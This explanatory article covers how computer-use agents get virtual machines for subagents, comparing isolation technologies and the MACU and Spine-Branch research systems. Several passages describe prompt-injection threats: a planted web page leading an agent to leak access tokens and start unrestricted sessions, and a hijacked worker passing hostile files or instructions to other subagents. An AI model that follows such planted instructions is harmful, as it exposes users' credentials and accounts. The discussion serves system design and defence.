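# How computer-use agents request virtual machines for their subagents: design, isolation, cost and risk

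## What computer-use agents, subagents and virtual machines are

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the pointer, clicking and typing. Developers use these agents to fill in forms, edit documents and work through websites that offer no programming interface. A long task can take one agent hours, so some systems let an agent split the work among subagents, which are further agents that it starts. Each subagent needs a screen to work on, and a virtual machine (VM) is a common way to provide one. A VM is a software computer that has its own operating system and shares a physical host with many others.

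A person or program has to decide whether a new virtual machine is worth creating, then create it, load software and data onto it, limit what it can access, pay for it and delete it. These decisions affect how much a task costs and how much damage a mistaken or hijacked agent can do.

### The screenshot loop

The model controls a computer only through the ordinary software around it, called the harness. The model takes in text and images and returns text, some of it as tool calls, which are structured requests such as "left click at these coordinates". The harness carries out these requests.

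Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle. The developer's application sends the model a task and a list of 17 available actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing. The model replies with one or more actions. The application performs them in order on a container or virtual machine and returns the results, usually with a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next actions. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting an action or the application reaches its limit on rounds. Anthropic's sample code sets that limit to ten by default, to prevent an endless loop from running up costs. OpenAI documents a similar loop with a limit of 20 responses. For its GPT-6 Astra model, it recommends a variant where the model writes short scripts to control the mouse and keyboard.

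The loop and the desktop can run on different computers. In OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), the loop runs in the developer's notebook, while the clicking and typing happen on a hosted Linux desktop. In this usage, a sandbox is any confined environment for an agent, whatever technology confines it.

A text-only agent carries most of what it needs in its context window, the text the model can take in at once. To start a second text agent, the harness copies the relevant passages into a new prompt. A desktop has far more state, most of it out of sight at any given moment. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) lists files, background processes, open browser tabs and login cookies, and notes that an agent often cannot observe this state again once the subtask that produced it has ended. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) adds clipboard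 contents, terminal sessions, network connections and application caches.

*Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes results that can leave the machine from those that can't. Artifacts, such as a downloaded file, an exported table or a written answer, are self-contained and survive the machine's deletion. An agent can pass on a logged-in session, or a form that is filled in but not yet submitted, only by passing on the machine itself.

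### Why agents start subagents, and why they collide

One reason to use subagents is to keep each agent's context short. Every step of the loop adds a screenshot and an action to the history, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a long serial run gives the agent more opportunities for error and more stale observations that can mislead it. A subagent starts with a short instruction and only the artifacts it needs. Subagents can also save time by working in parallel. In a travel task that Koh and colleagues describe, one subagent reads hotel reviews while another searches for flights, and a manager, the agent that split the task, combines what they find. However, the same researchers found that work consisting largely of consecutive steps took longer with subagents, because the manager's deliberation added delay and there was little to run in parallel.

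If both subagents worked on one ordinary desktop, they would share a single pointer and a single keyboard focus, the place where typed text goes. Anthropic tells developers to run a batch of actions strictly in order, because typing enters text into whatever the preceding click selected. If one subagent clicks the browser's address bar and the other clicks a spreadsheet cell before the first one types, the web address ends up in the spreadsheet. This happens even though each subagent acts sensibly on its last screenshot, because those screenshots are out of date.

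Checks in the harness do not fully solve this. *Metis* (2026), a control layer for tool-using agents, checks which application is in front before it allows a click or keystroke, but by default it reuses the result for 250 milliseconds, during which the focus can change. A second agent clicking on the same screen would make such changes routine. A lock that gave one agent the desktop for a whole sequence of actions would prevent the collisions, but the other agent would have to wait. Even then, the two would share a browser profile, so one agent could sign the other out of a website.

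### Four isolation boundaries

Separate desktops need a boundary between them. Technically, boundaries differ mainly in how they handle the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, devices and running programs. Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel.

A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel keeps apart from other groups. It has its own files and programs but no kernel of its own, so it starts quickly. Cua's *How sandboxes work*, the documentation of a sandbox product for computer-use agents, describes a Linux container with a graphical desktop and remote display layered on top. The weakness of containers is that they share a kernel, so "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them" (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

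gVisor, an open-source sandbox, places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This user-space kernel intercepts the container's system calls and decides what reaches the real one. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment for healthcare agents, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay in opening a network connection and 20 to 40 percent overhead on sequential file reads. Against the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that a model takes to respond, that is little. gVisor's *Performance Guide* finds no penalty on pure computation and a small, mostly fixed cost in memory; programs that make many system calls suffer most. Graphical work is possible too. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, with web browsers inside gVisor as well.

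A microVM is a virtual machine with nearly all optional components removed. It boots its own kernel and is separated from the host by a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among virtual ones. The best-known example is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for short-lived server tasks. Firecracker gives each microVM a network device, a disk and a one-button keyboard. Emulating fewer devices leaves an attacker less code to exploit. AWS reports that a microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds on one of its bare-metal servers. A summary of Amazon's research paper, *Firecracker* (2020), puts the memory overhead at about 3 megabytes per microVM, compared with 131 for QEMU, a general-purpose machine emulator. LWN puts Firecracker's overhead at under 5 megabytes.

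These start times understate how long a desktop takes to become usable. According to the specification quoted in a developer's blog post, *Firecracker* (2021), the measurement ends when the guest system launches its first process. The window manager, the browser and any login come afterwards. AWS also built Firecracker without graphics support, so a desktop inside it has to draw to a virtual display in memory. Huang and colleagues therefore consider microVMs poorly suited to rich desktop interaction. Suppliers still use them for desktops. E2B builds its agent sandboxes on Firecracker, according to *Tracekit Box*, and OpenAI lists E2B's desktop product among the environments its models can control.

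A full VM emulates a complete computer and boots an unmodified operating system. Cua uses full VMs for macOS, Windows and Android, where a Linux container is no substitute. Full VMs are slow to start. The 2021 *Firecracker* post reports about a minute for a rented cloud VM and at least 20 seconds or so with QEMU. These are one person's informal, old timings, but they illustrate the delay that booting a full desktop can add in the middle of a task.

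| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Start time | Memory beyond the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | No kernel to boot | No second kernel |
| Container behind gVisor | The kernel, reached through a user-space kernel | Mostly Docker's own start-up, per gVisor | Small and mostly fixed, per gVisor |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Physical hardware, through a hypervisor | Under 125 ms to first process, per AWS | About 3 MB, per *Firecracker* (2020) |
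| Full VM | Physical hardware, through a hypervisor and many emulated devices | About 20 seconds to a minute, per *Firecracker* (2021) | 131 MB with QEMU, per *Firecracker* (2020) |

### Images, snapshots, clones and warm pools

The provisioner is the service that creates, assigns, meters and destroys machines. It can create a machine from an image, which Cua defines as a fixed description of a machine's starting state, covering its operating system, packages, files and setup commands. Two machines created from the same image start out alike but become different over time.

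A snapshot is a saved state of a particular machine, and a clone is a new machine that starts from another machine's saved or live state. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues discuss, a clone receives its parent's memory, running programs and open sessions as well as its disk, and resumes where the parent stopped. A subagent using the clone therefore doesn't have to log in or open the right documents, but a clone of a machine signed in to a bank is also signed in to the bank. Some products don't offer snapshots. Version 0.7.0 of Cua's software, for example, doesn't implement them for either local or hosted sandboxes.

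With a warm pool, the provisioner instead avoids the wait by starting a set of machines in advance and assigning one to each request. In Cua's hosted service, returning a machine does not shrink the pool, so the operator keeps holding capacity until someone lowers the pool's target or deletes the pool.

### From tool call to deleted machine

Early agent products often put everything in one container: the harness, the code that the model wrote, and the passwords and access tokens for outside services. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the container had to start before the model could begin reasoning, and a container crash ended the run. Worse, an attacker who planted instructions in a web page (prompt injection) could steal the tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the attacker could then use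 the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the container and let it request one through a tool call only when the task needs one. The median wait for a first response fell by roughly 60 percent. With the parts separated in this way, a request for a subagent's machine runs through these steps:

1. The manager's model emits a tool call that describes a subtask and asks for a desktop. The call is text and requires no credential. A password is in the model's context only if someone put it there, as Anthropic suggests for tasks that need a login, with a warning that this makes prompt injection more harmful.

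2. The harness validates the call. It checks that the tool exists, that the arguments make sense and that this agent may use it. OpenAI's sample harness stops with an error at any tool name it does not expect. The harness holds the key for calling the model; in Anthropic's service it never sees the credentials for outside services.

3. The provisioner compares the request with its limits: a quota on machines held at once, perhaps a budget for spending. It then refuses, queues the request, or creates or assigns a machine. The credentials for the cloud account, and with them the power to make more machines, belong here. If a container fails in Anthropic's design, the model receives the failure as a tool error and can decide to try again with a new one.

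4. The provisioner or harness prepares the machine with files and network rules. Credentials can enter at this point. A clone brings its parent's cookies along, and Anthropic uses an access token to copy in a code repository during setup, so that the agent can later upload changes without handling the token.

5. The subagent works in its own screenshot loop. For outside services, a proxy can add the secret on the way out. *Tracekit Box* leaves only a placeholder in the VM, and a proxy on the host substitutes the real value, for named hosts and in one header of the request.

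6. The harness collects the results. Koh and colleagues have it compare the machine's files before and after, and the manager picks which ones to keep. A secret saved in one of those files leaves the machine with it.

7. The provisioner destroys the machine, along with every cookie and file on it. OpenAI advises developers to set a timeout, to release the session even after a failed run, and to check the supplier's dashboard if cleanup fails.

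Step 5 is the hardest step to secure for a computer-use agent. Header substitution works for keys that programs send to one another, but a password typed into a web form travels in the body of the request, where *Tracekit Box* blocks the placeholder. However the password is supplied, the browser holds a session cookie after a successful login. The machine then carries what Huang and colleagues call ambient authority, the privileges an agent gains because they are present on the computer it controls. Deleting the machine removes that copy of the cookie, but the website may keep accepting the session until it expires or someone revokes it.

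### Who asks, who grants, what passes on, what sets the limit

Systems that give machines to subagents differ most on four questions, and a product's interface can be misleading about the answers.

A model can request a virtual machine (VM) directly, or it can write a plan and leave the rest to a scheduler. Koh and colleagues built their system the second way, with ordinary code that launches a subagent on its own VM for each part of the plan that is ready. In that design, the model's plan determines how many VMs the task will use, but the model never requests one.

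If the harness forwards every well-formed request for a virtual machine and the provisioner fulfils every request it receives, the model in effect approves its own requests. Approval is a separate decision only if something outside the model can refuse a request and the model has no access to credentials that would let it bypass the refusal.

What does the new machine inherit? *Metis* offers an exact rule for one part of the answer, the tools. If the parent agent has the tools *T*<sub>p</sub>, the child's profile allows *T*<sub>r</sub>, the particular call allows *T*<sub>c</sub> and the profile forbids *D*<sub>r</sub>, then

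*T*<sub>child</sub> = (*T*<sub>p</sub> ∩ *T*<sub>r</sub> ∩ *T*<sub>c</sub>) \ *D*<sub>r</sub>

The child gets only tools that appear on all three lists, minus the forbidden ones, so it never gets a tool that its parent lacks. Files, live sessions, credentials and network access need separate rules. For example, *Metis* can give a child agent a separate working copy of a code repository, which keeps the two agents' edits apart but doesn't separate their network access, host resources or credentials. Anthropic recommends a dedicated VM or container with minimal privileges and no sensitive data. OpenAI asks for more in a deployed service, including separate authentication for each session and an egress policy, which sets rules for the outside addresses a machine may contact.

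Koh and colleagues allowed at most four subagents to run at once in their main experiments, and Zhang and colleagues at most six. Such caps limit how many machines run at the same time, but not how many a task uses from start to finish, which is closer to what the customer pays for. A cap on each agent's fan-out, the number of subagents it may start, limits the total even less if subagents can start their own subagents. With a fan-out of four and three levels below the manager, the total is 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 machines, even though no agent has exceeded its cap. A provisioner can stop this growth if it counts machines and spending across the whole tree, but not if it checks each agent separately.

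## Multi-Agent Computer Use (Carnegie Mellon): a manager that hands each subtask a machine

In June 2026 Koh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published MACU, short for multi-agent computer use. They argue that a team of computer-use agents should replace the usual single agent on long tasks. MACU has a manager, which plans but cannot operate a computer itself, and identical subagents, each with its own virtual machine. In the main experiments the manager was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the subagents ran Qwen3.6-27B, a weaker model that the researchers hosted themselves. An ordinary program, the MACU runtime, sits between the manager and the subagents and turns the manager's plan into running machines.

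### The plan and its revisions

The manager uses the user's request and a screenshot of the starting desktop to write a graph of subtasks in JSON, a structured text format. Each subtask has an instruction and a list of the subtasks whose results it needs. These dependencies may not form a circle, because no subtask in the circle could start. The manager always does the last subtask itself, combining the results into an answer.

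The runtime then works through the graph in a loop:

1. It looks for ready subtasks, meaning those that have not started and whose dependencies are all complete. If *r* subagents are already working, it starts up to *N* − *r* more. The main experiments set *N* to 4.

2. When a subagent finishes, the manager reads its answer and last screenshots. The manager can accept the work or send the subagent back with a changed instruction.

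3. The manager decides which new files to keep and whether to revise the graph. It can add subtasks, remove or rewrite those that have not started, and cancel those that are running. It can't alter completed ones.

4. If fewer than *N* subagents are working, the runtime asks the manager whether to use the idle capacity, for instance by trying a doubtful subtask a second way.

5. When only the final subtask remains, the manager writes the answer and, where the task requires it, picks the one machine whose end state will count as the result.

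In one run, the user wanted flights from London to Seoul and a choice between two hotels. The search for "The Joseon Hotel Seoul" on Booking.com found nothing, so the manager added a new subtask listing other spellings to try, such as "Josun Palace". It also added a second flight search on another website.

A replanning budget *B*, set to 10, limits these revisions. Koh and colleagues give two rules for counting them. In the body of the paper, each edit to the graph uses one unit. In the manager's prompt, a decision uses one unit however many edits it contains, and a decision to change nothing uses none. This affects the number of machines, because under the prompt's rule one unit can cover several new subtasks.

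### An implicit request

The runtime uses a label to infer which subtasks need a virtual machine, because the manager never requests one explicitly. The label marks a subtask as work for a computer-use agent. The prompt requires it for any subtask that involves visiting a website, clicking or typing, and the runtime rejects a graph in which no subtask has it.

The manager does choose the state in which a machine starts. By default, the subagent gets a fresh machine. The manager can set the field `init_from` to an earlier subtask, and the new subagent then continues from that subtask's final state, including open tabs, half-typed text and downloaded files. It can set `variant_of` to a subtask it wants to attempt again by a different method, and the new subagent then starts from the state in which that subtask began. The manager's prompt includes the fact that the program will clone a machine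 in both cases, so the manager has the information it needs to plan the machines along with the subtasks.

The runtime and a process it launches for each subagent, both ordinary software, create the machines. The runtime claims, snapshots and clones them, and the process starts the emulator and records the network ports through which the runtime can reach it. The manager can only return JSON, and the subagent's model can only act on the screen of the machine it has received.

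The runtime can refuse a request only on formal grounds. It checks that the dependencies exist and are not circular, holds back ready subtasks while four others are running, and stops accepting changes once the budget is spent. The manager alone decides whether a subtask warrants a machine. Its prompt advises it to prefer few, coarse subtasks, but the model can ignore this advice. The prompt gives the example of a user who wants the cheapest hotel in New York, where searching four booking sites in parallel would be wrong because the user did not ask for a comparison.

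None of the settings that Koh and colleagues list caps the total number of machines. The closest limit is on time, since four subagents at once and three hours per web task allow at most 12 hours of combined subagent work. This still doesn't limit how many machines exist, because *N* counts only subagents at work. Finished machines, or their saved states, may have to stay until the end in case a later subtask resumes from one or the manager picks one as the final result.

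In practice, the graphs stayed small. On the longest tasks, they grew during a run from an average of 6.0 subtasks to 7.6, including the manager's own.

### Claiming, copying and deleting machines

Koh and colleagues built two versions of the provisioning system, one on VMware's commercial virtualization software and one for research clusters where VMware or Docker is inconvenient.

In the VMware version, the runtime draws on a pool of machines that exists before the run. For an independent subtask, it claims a machine in one indivisible step, so two subtasks can't take the same one. It also saves a snapshot under the subtask's name. A subtask that continues from an earlier one can take over that subtask's machine, in which case the runtime skips the usual setup because it would overwrite the inherited desktop. To retry a subtask by another method, the runtime makes a full clone of the state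 saved before the original attempt, so both attempts can run at once without changing each other's files. If the original attempt has finished and the runtime has already released its machine, the retry gets a fresh one from the pool.

The cluster version runs QEMU inside an Apptainer container. Each fresh machine is an overlay, a file that holds only that machine's changes to a shared base image. The runtime passes on a machine's state by cloning that machine's overlay. If the chain of overlays behind it includes a saved memory state, QEMU restores that too, so the new subagent finds the programs still running.

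At the end of a run, the runtime first kills the QEMU processes that own the run's overlays. It leaves other QEMU processes running, which matters on a shared cluster, where another run's machines may be on the same host. It then deletes the overlays in each chain, children before parents, because an overlay is useless without the files it builds on.

A simple request on Petfinder, a pet adoption website, used five subagents. The user wanted a list of short-haired dogs within 100 miles that got on with children and cats and had been on the site for at least 30 days. The first subagent ran out of time before it had set all the filters. The manager added a second that opened a web address with the filters already in it, and a third that resumed from a page showing 550 results with two filters missing. A fourth started from a correctly filtered page and was told only to read out the dogs, and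 a fifth started from scratch. The third subagent's search produced the final list. The manager added most of these subagents to recover lost progress rather than to divide the work.

The new subtask also inherits any logins. One good candidate for `init_from`, according to the manager's prompt, is a subtask that timed out after logging in to a website. No one has to approve the session transfer separately. Koh and colleagues tested MACU on benchmarks and say that its current form is not for live user accounts.

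### How files and findings move

Subagents in MACU don't communicate with one another and their machines never connect, but the manager can pass files, such as spreadsheets, between them. When a subagent finishes, the manager picks the files to keep from a list of new and modified ones and gives each a unique name. The runtime copies them to an archive on the host. The manager can later attach an archived file to a subtask that has not started, and the runtime uploads it to the same path on the new machine.

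The prompt tells the manager to archive documents, images and data and to ignore browser caches and cookie databases, so cookies should move between machines only when the manager passes on a whole machine state. This too is an instruction that the model might not follow. Koh and colleagues warn that in a real deployment, screenshots and archived files could contain credentials or private documents.

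A new subagent receives only its own instruction, so the manager has to add any earlier finding it needs, such as a price or an address, as text. Each such revision uses one unit of the replanning budget. That budget also covers new attempts, so a manager that passes on many findings has less left for retries.

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaGUI, a system that shares files more directly. It also has a planner and parallel workers, but each worker's desktop runs in a Docker container, and all the containers can read and write one shared folder. Once a worker saves a file, every other worker can use it without a model call in between. However, two workers can overwrite each other's output, which the planner tries to prevent by assigning them separate parts of a shared document. A hijacked worker could also leave a malicious file where the others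 will find it. In MACU, the manager would first have to select such a file, but it selects for useful results and has no instructions to check for attacks.

### Four benchmarks

Koh and colleagues compared MACU with a single Qwen3.6-27B agent on four sets of tasks. OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks, and scripts grade them by checking the result. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and WebTailBench-v2 has 609 web tasks of less common kinds. A language model judges success on these two web sets.

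The fourth, *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), has the longest tasks. To build it, the researchers recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain, who labelled 2,380 stretches of their own browsing history. The researchers kept 696 of these and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to chain related ones into 90 longer tasks. They wrote another 30 themselves and selected 80 hard ones that GPT-5.4 had expanded from the browsing data. One task asks for a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, travel between them, and places to stay and eat. Each task has 3 to 12 specific requirements, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them. A language model grades the runs. On 120 runs that people also graded, its verdict on overall success matched theirs 92.6% of the time. Odysseys has four authors, including all three who wrote MACU.

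| Benchmark | Success, single agent | Success, MACU with Qwen manager | Success, MACU with Opus 4.6 manager | Median minutes, single agent | Median minutes, MACU with Opus 4.6 manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 18.5 | 33.6 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% | 39.0 | 55.2 |
| Odysseys | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 162.4 | 110.3 |

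MACU with the Opus manager succeeded more often on all four benchmarks. It was faster on OSWorld and Odysseys and slower on the other two. Online-Mind2Web plans began with an average of 2.1 subtasks, one of which is always the manager's summary, so nearly every task started with a single subagent and had almost nothing to run in parallel. The graph later doubled in size as the manager added retries.

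The gain was largest on tasks that consisted of separate lookups, such as WebTailBench's price comparisons, where success rose from 3.7% to 33.9%. On Odysseys, MACU helped most with the easier tasks, raising success from 22.2% to 82.2%, compared with a rise from 1.8% to 9.2% on the hard ones. Hard tasks make up more than half of the benchmark but only about 8 of the 51 additional successes.

Koh and colleagues reserved 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory for each MACU task, four times what the single agent got. Multiplied by median task time, MACU's reserved capacity was about 2.7 times the single agent's on Odysseys, even though MACU finished sooner there, and about 7 times on Online-Mind2Web. Calls to the Opus manager added between $0.21 and $0.90 per task.

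### Where the gain comes from

MACU differs from the single Qwen agent in several ways at once. It gives the task more machines and more actions, lets a model revise the plan, and adds Opus 4.6, which the single agent does not use.

Koh and colleagues varied the budget *B* to test the value of revising the plan. The success rate was 25.0% with *B* = 0, which amounts to a single agent, and 27.8% with an initial plan that the manager could not change. It rose to 47.2% with *B* = 5 and 58.3% with *B* = 10, so nearly all the improvement came from changing the plan during the run. However, the test covers only 36 OSWorld tasks, so each task accounts for 2.8 percentage points, and the difference between *B* = 5 and *B* = 10 is only four tasks.

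The test setting also favors the method. The subagents ran Qwen3.5-4B, which gained more from MACU than the other four models the researchers tried on these tasks. Working alone, it did slightly worse than the smaller 2B model. Qwen3.6-27B gained 19.5 points on the same 36 tasks, from 47.2% to 66.7%, but only 4.7 points on the full OSWorld benchmark. The ablation is decent evidence that replanning helps, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the benefit.

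More actions mean more chances to succeed, so the researchers also gave a single agent extra attempts. In this baseline, called pass@8, the agent tries a task up to eight times and stops when the benchmark's grader reports success. This favours the single agent, since outside a benchmark there is no grader to signal when to stop. MACU still solved more tasks for the same number of actions, up to a total of 200, after which both levelled off. Extra actions alone therefore don't explain MACU's better results on these tasks. But the action count leaves out the manager's calls, and only MACU had Opus writing the instructions.

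When Qwen3.6-27B replaced Opus as manager and also served as the subagent, MACU's gain shrank to 1.1 points on OSWorld, 0.2 on Online-Mind2Web and 3.0 on WebTailBench-v2. Most of the improvement on those three benchmarks depended on the stronger manager. Part of Opus's contribution was knowledge, as in one OSWorld task where a subagent discovered that the font it needed was not installed, and Opus gave the next subagent the exact terminal commands to install it. On Odysseys, however, MACU gained 23.5 points with the Qwen manager, compared with 25.5 with Opus, which is the paper's best evidence that the arrangement itself helps.

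Running machines in parallel seems to improve speed more than success. On the easy Odysseys tasks, MACU succeeded on 53.3% with one subagent at a time and 60.4% with four, while the median time fell from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, excluding delays at the model server.

### The single agent as a rival

A developer who can afford Opus as a manager could instead have it operate the computer directly. In tests by Jang and colleagues, Opus 4.6 working alone completed 44.5% of Odysseys within 100 steps, at about $2.50 and 30 minutes per task. With 200 steps, it completed 76.5%. MACU, with Opus as the manager and Qwen operating the machines, completed 34.0%. Its Opus fees were lower, at $0.90, but that excludes the cost of running Qwen and the machines. Koh and colleagues did not report results with Opus subagents, so it is unknown whether MACU would exceed 76.5% with them.

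More steps do not help every model. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved one of 76 hard tasks in its first 100 steps and no others in the next 100. For a model like that, a manager that breaks up the work may be a better use of computing time than extra steps.

The 8.5% baseline for MACU's gain on Odysseys may also be too low. Qwen3.6-27B got that score with up to 200 steps, yet Jang and colleagues measured 13.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, an older and smaller model, with up to 100. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their Qwen agents fell short of the scores in the Qwen3.5 releases. Jang and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5 models often stopped without reporting what they had found, so they prompted the models for a summary at the end. MACU's manager always writes one. If the single agent in the comparison got no such prompt, part of the gain came from the summary rather than the machines.

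Zhang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, reran MACU on Odysseys with the newer Opus 4.8 as manager. With Qwen3.6-27B as the subagent, success rose from 24.0% for the single agent to 28.5%, a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 25.5 in the earlier run. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 42.0% to 58.5%. Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest of the three alone, fell from 55.0% to 50.5%, while the cost per task rose from $1.20 to $5.75. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to MACU's design, which doesn't account for the fact that the states of two machines can't be merged.

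Zhang and colleagues' results also need caution, partly because they halved the replanning budget to 5 and gave each subagent 60 steps, compared with 100 for the single agent, although they allowed six subagents at once. Their scores are also hard to compare with those of Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. GPT-5.4-mini alone completed 42.0% of the tasks in Zhang's tests and 10.5% in Jang's. The two groups ran the model differently, and Zhang's judge graded all of a task's requirements in one pass, while Jang's graded each separately. The differences within each study are safer to use. Across the two studies, MACU's effect on Odysseys ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 25.5, depending on the subagent's model and how well the single agent was set up.

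Yu and colleagues offer some independent support for parallel desktops. ParaGUI completed 46.4% of their 233 benchmark tasks, 12.9 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best single agent they tested. It also used less than half as many tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. But they designed the benchmark to test parallel work, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests would justify a second machine.

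## Spine-Branch (Scale AI): planning around machines that cannot be merged

MACU's manager can pass a finished subtask's machine to another subagent, but a subtask that needs the live state of two machines can get only one. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, published Spine-Branch, in which the manager plans around this limit before any machine starts. One chain of subtasks, called the spine, uses the same desktop throughout the task. The other subtasks, called branches, run on throwaway machines and return their results as artifacts.

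### Why two machines cannot become one

Suppose one subagent has logged in to an airline's website, and another, on its own VM, has filled in half of a hotel booking form. A third subagent is supposed to finish both bookings. It can start on a copy of either machine, but no provisioner can give it one with both the airline login and the half-completed hotel form.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "single-parent VM inheritance" to mean that a new VM starts either from a base image or as a clone of one existing VM. They say this is true of all mainstream virtualization software, including VMware, QEMU, Hyper-V and Xen. To combine two running machines, the software would have to reconcile two memories with different contents at the same addresses and two disks whose files have changed independently. Programmers can merge two edited versions of a text file line by line, but there is no comparable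 method for two browsers with different tabs, cookies and half-typed forms.

An agent can still rebuild some of the missing state. The third subagent could start on the airline machine and fill in the hotel form again. This takes a few steps for a short form but many for a route map with a dozen stops, so the important planning decision is which state would take many steps to rebuild.

Copying one machine many times is much easier than merging several machines into one. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a system that tries several candidate actions before it commits to one. It saves the main VM's disk and memory, starts one VM per candidate from a private copy, and shows the resulting screenshots to a judge. For *W* tasks with *K* candidates each, this takes *W* main machines and *WK* extra ones, or 24 machines for four tasks with five candidates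 each. The system resets the main VM to the saved state and never merges the copies.

MACU also has the single-parent limit, since its `init_from` field accepts only one source. Its prompt for the initial plan doesn't offer this field, so the manager can use it only when revising the plan. By then, several subagents may already have built up state on separate machines. The Spine-Branch manager, by contrast, has to choose each subtask's parent machine at the start.

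### The graph and its three constraints

The plan is a graph

*G* = (*V*, *E*<sub>vm</sub>, *E*<sub>art</sub>, *ρ*), where *V* = *W* ∪ {*a*}

Here *W* is the set of subtasks for computer-use agents, and *a* is the manager's final summary. A state edge in *E*<sub>vm</sub> from *u* to *v* means that *v* starts on a clone of *u*'s machine in its final state. An artifact edge in *E*<sub>art</sub> means that *v* receives a result that *u* saved. The function *ρ* labels each subtask as spine or branch. As in MACU, the edges cannot form a cycle.

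Writing deg<sup>−</sup> for the number of edges that arrive at a subtask, deg<sup>+</sup> for the number that leave it, and *B* for the set of branches, Zhang and colleagues impose three constraints:

- deg<sup>−</sup><sub>vm</sub>(*v*) ≤ 1 for every *v* in *W*. A subtask inherits its machine from at most one other subtask. If no state edge arrives, it gets a fresh machine.
- deg<sup>+</sup><sub>vm</sub>(*b*) = 0 for every *b* in *B*. No subtask may continue from a branch's machine, so the scheduler can delete that machine as soon as the branch ends.
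- deg<sup>+</sup><sub>art</sub>(*b*) ≥ 1 for every *b* in *B*. Every branch must supply an artifact to some other node, because nothing else of its work survives.

These three constraints alone don't guarantee a single spine, since two unconnected spine subtasks would satisfy them all. The researchers define the spine as a single chain, and the manager's prompt repeats this as a hard rule. A branch may start on a clone of a spine machine, which also gives it any logins on that machine.

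In the booking example, the airline login and the hotel form both belong on the spine. One subagent logs in to the airline, and the next fills in the hotel form on a clone of the same machine. The final subagent then has both the login and the completed form, but the first two can't work at the same time.

The manager writes the whole graph in one model call. An ordinary program checks the references and works out the spine, and a scheduler starts subtasks as they become ready. As in MACU, the model requests machines only by putting subtasks in a plan, and the software doesn't check whether a subtask is worth a machine.

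The plan sets the number of machines in advance, since each subtask gets one and the manager adds none later. If each subagent may take *M* steps, the task can take at most |*W*| × *M* steps, where |*W*| is the number of subtasks. A provisioner could compare this figure with a budget before starting anything. Zhang and colleagues describe no such check and list no maximum for |*W*|. Their manager planned about five subtasks per task.

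### A camper-van trip, machine by machine

One Odysseys task asks for a five-day camper-van trip around Iceland with driving times, at least 12 sights, legal campgrounds and backup plans for bad weather. The user also wants certain pages left open: the interactive route map, five campground pages and three attraction pages. With the machines labelled A to D, the algorithm handles the task as follows:

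1. The manager plans four subtasks. Building the route map is the first on the spine, because the map would take longest to rebuild. Finding campgrounds and finding backup routes are branches. The last spine subtask writes the itinerary and opens the remaining pages.

2. The first three subtasks don't depend on one another, so the scheduler starts them together on fresh machines. The map goes on A, the campgrounds on B and the backup routes on C.

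3. When the campground subagent finishes, the system stores its findings and web addresses as an artifact, and the scheduler deletes B. It does the same with C. It keeps A, which is on the spine.

4. Once all three are done, the scheduler clones A to create D. The last subagent finds the map already open on D and the other findings in its instruction. It opens the campground and attraction pages and writes the itinerary.

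5. The manager writes the answer from the artifacts and the final state of D. The system keeps D, because it has the open pages that the user asked for.

MACU split the research in the same way, but its last subagent could inherit only one machine, and it inherited the one with the campground pages. The machine with the route map was lost, so the subagent had to rebuild the map. Had it inherited the map machine instead, it could easily have reopened the campground pages from their addresses.

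The published algorithm never deletes A. It deletes only machines that are off the spine, and it creates each later spine machine by cloning. Code that followed it literally would leave one unused machine for every spine subtask except the last, or about one per task, since tasks average 1.9 spine subtasks. The manager's prompt describes the spine as a single continuing VM, so the actual software may reuse the machine. Anyone building from the pseudocode would need to add the missing deletion.

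The fixed plan also makes recovery harder. If a website blocks the campground subagent, the scheduler still marks the subtask as finished, and the last subagent has to work with whatever the branch saved. In the same situation, MACU's manager could add another attempt.

Artifacts are a security risk too. The system copies their text into the next subagent's instruction without showing it to the manager first. If a malicious web page caused a branch to save hostile instructions, they would reach a subagent on the spine, where the valuable logins are likely to be. Deleting the branch's machine wouldn't help, because the text would already have left it. Zhang and colleagues measured success and cost but didn't test attacks.

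### Reminders to save before the machine disappears

A subagent that runs out of steps before saving its findings leaves an empty branch. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with step-budget prompting, which adds a short notice to the subagent's instruction at every step. The notice gives the number of steps left, and its advice depends on the fraction *t*/*M*, where *t* is the number of steps already taken and *M* is the limit:

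- Below one half, it tells the subagent to work efficiently and avoid repeated checks.
- From one half to three quarters, it tells the subagent to put the deliverable ahead of further exploration.
- From three quarters on, it tells the subagent to stop exploring and save its best answer immediately.

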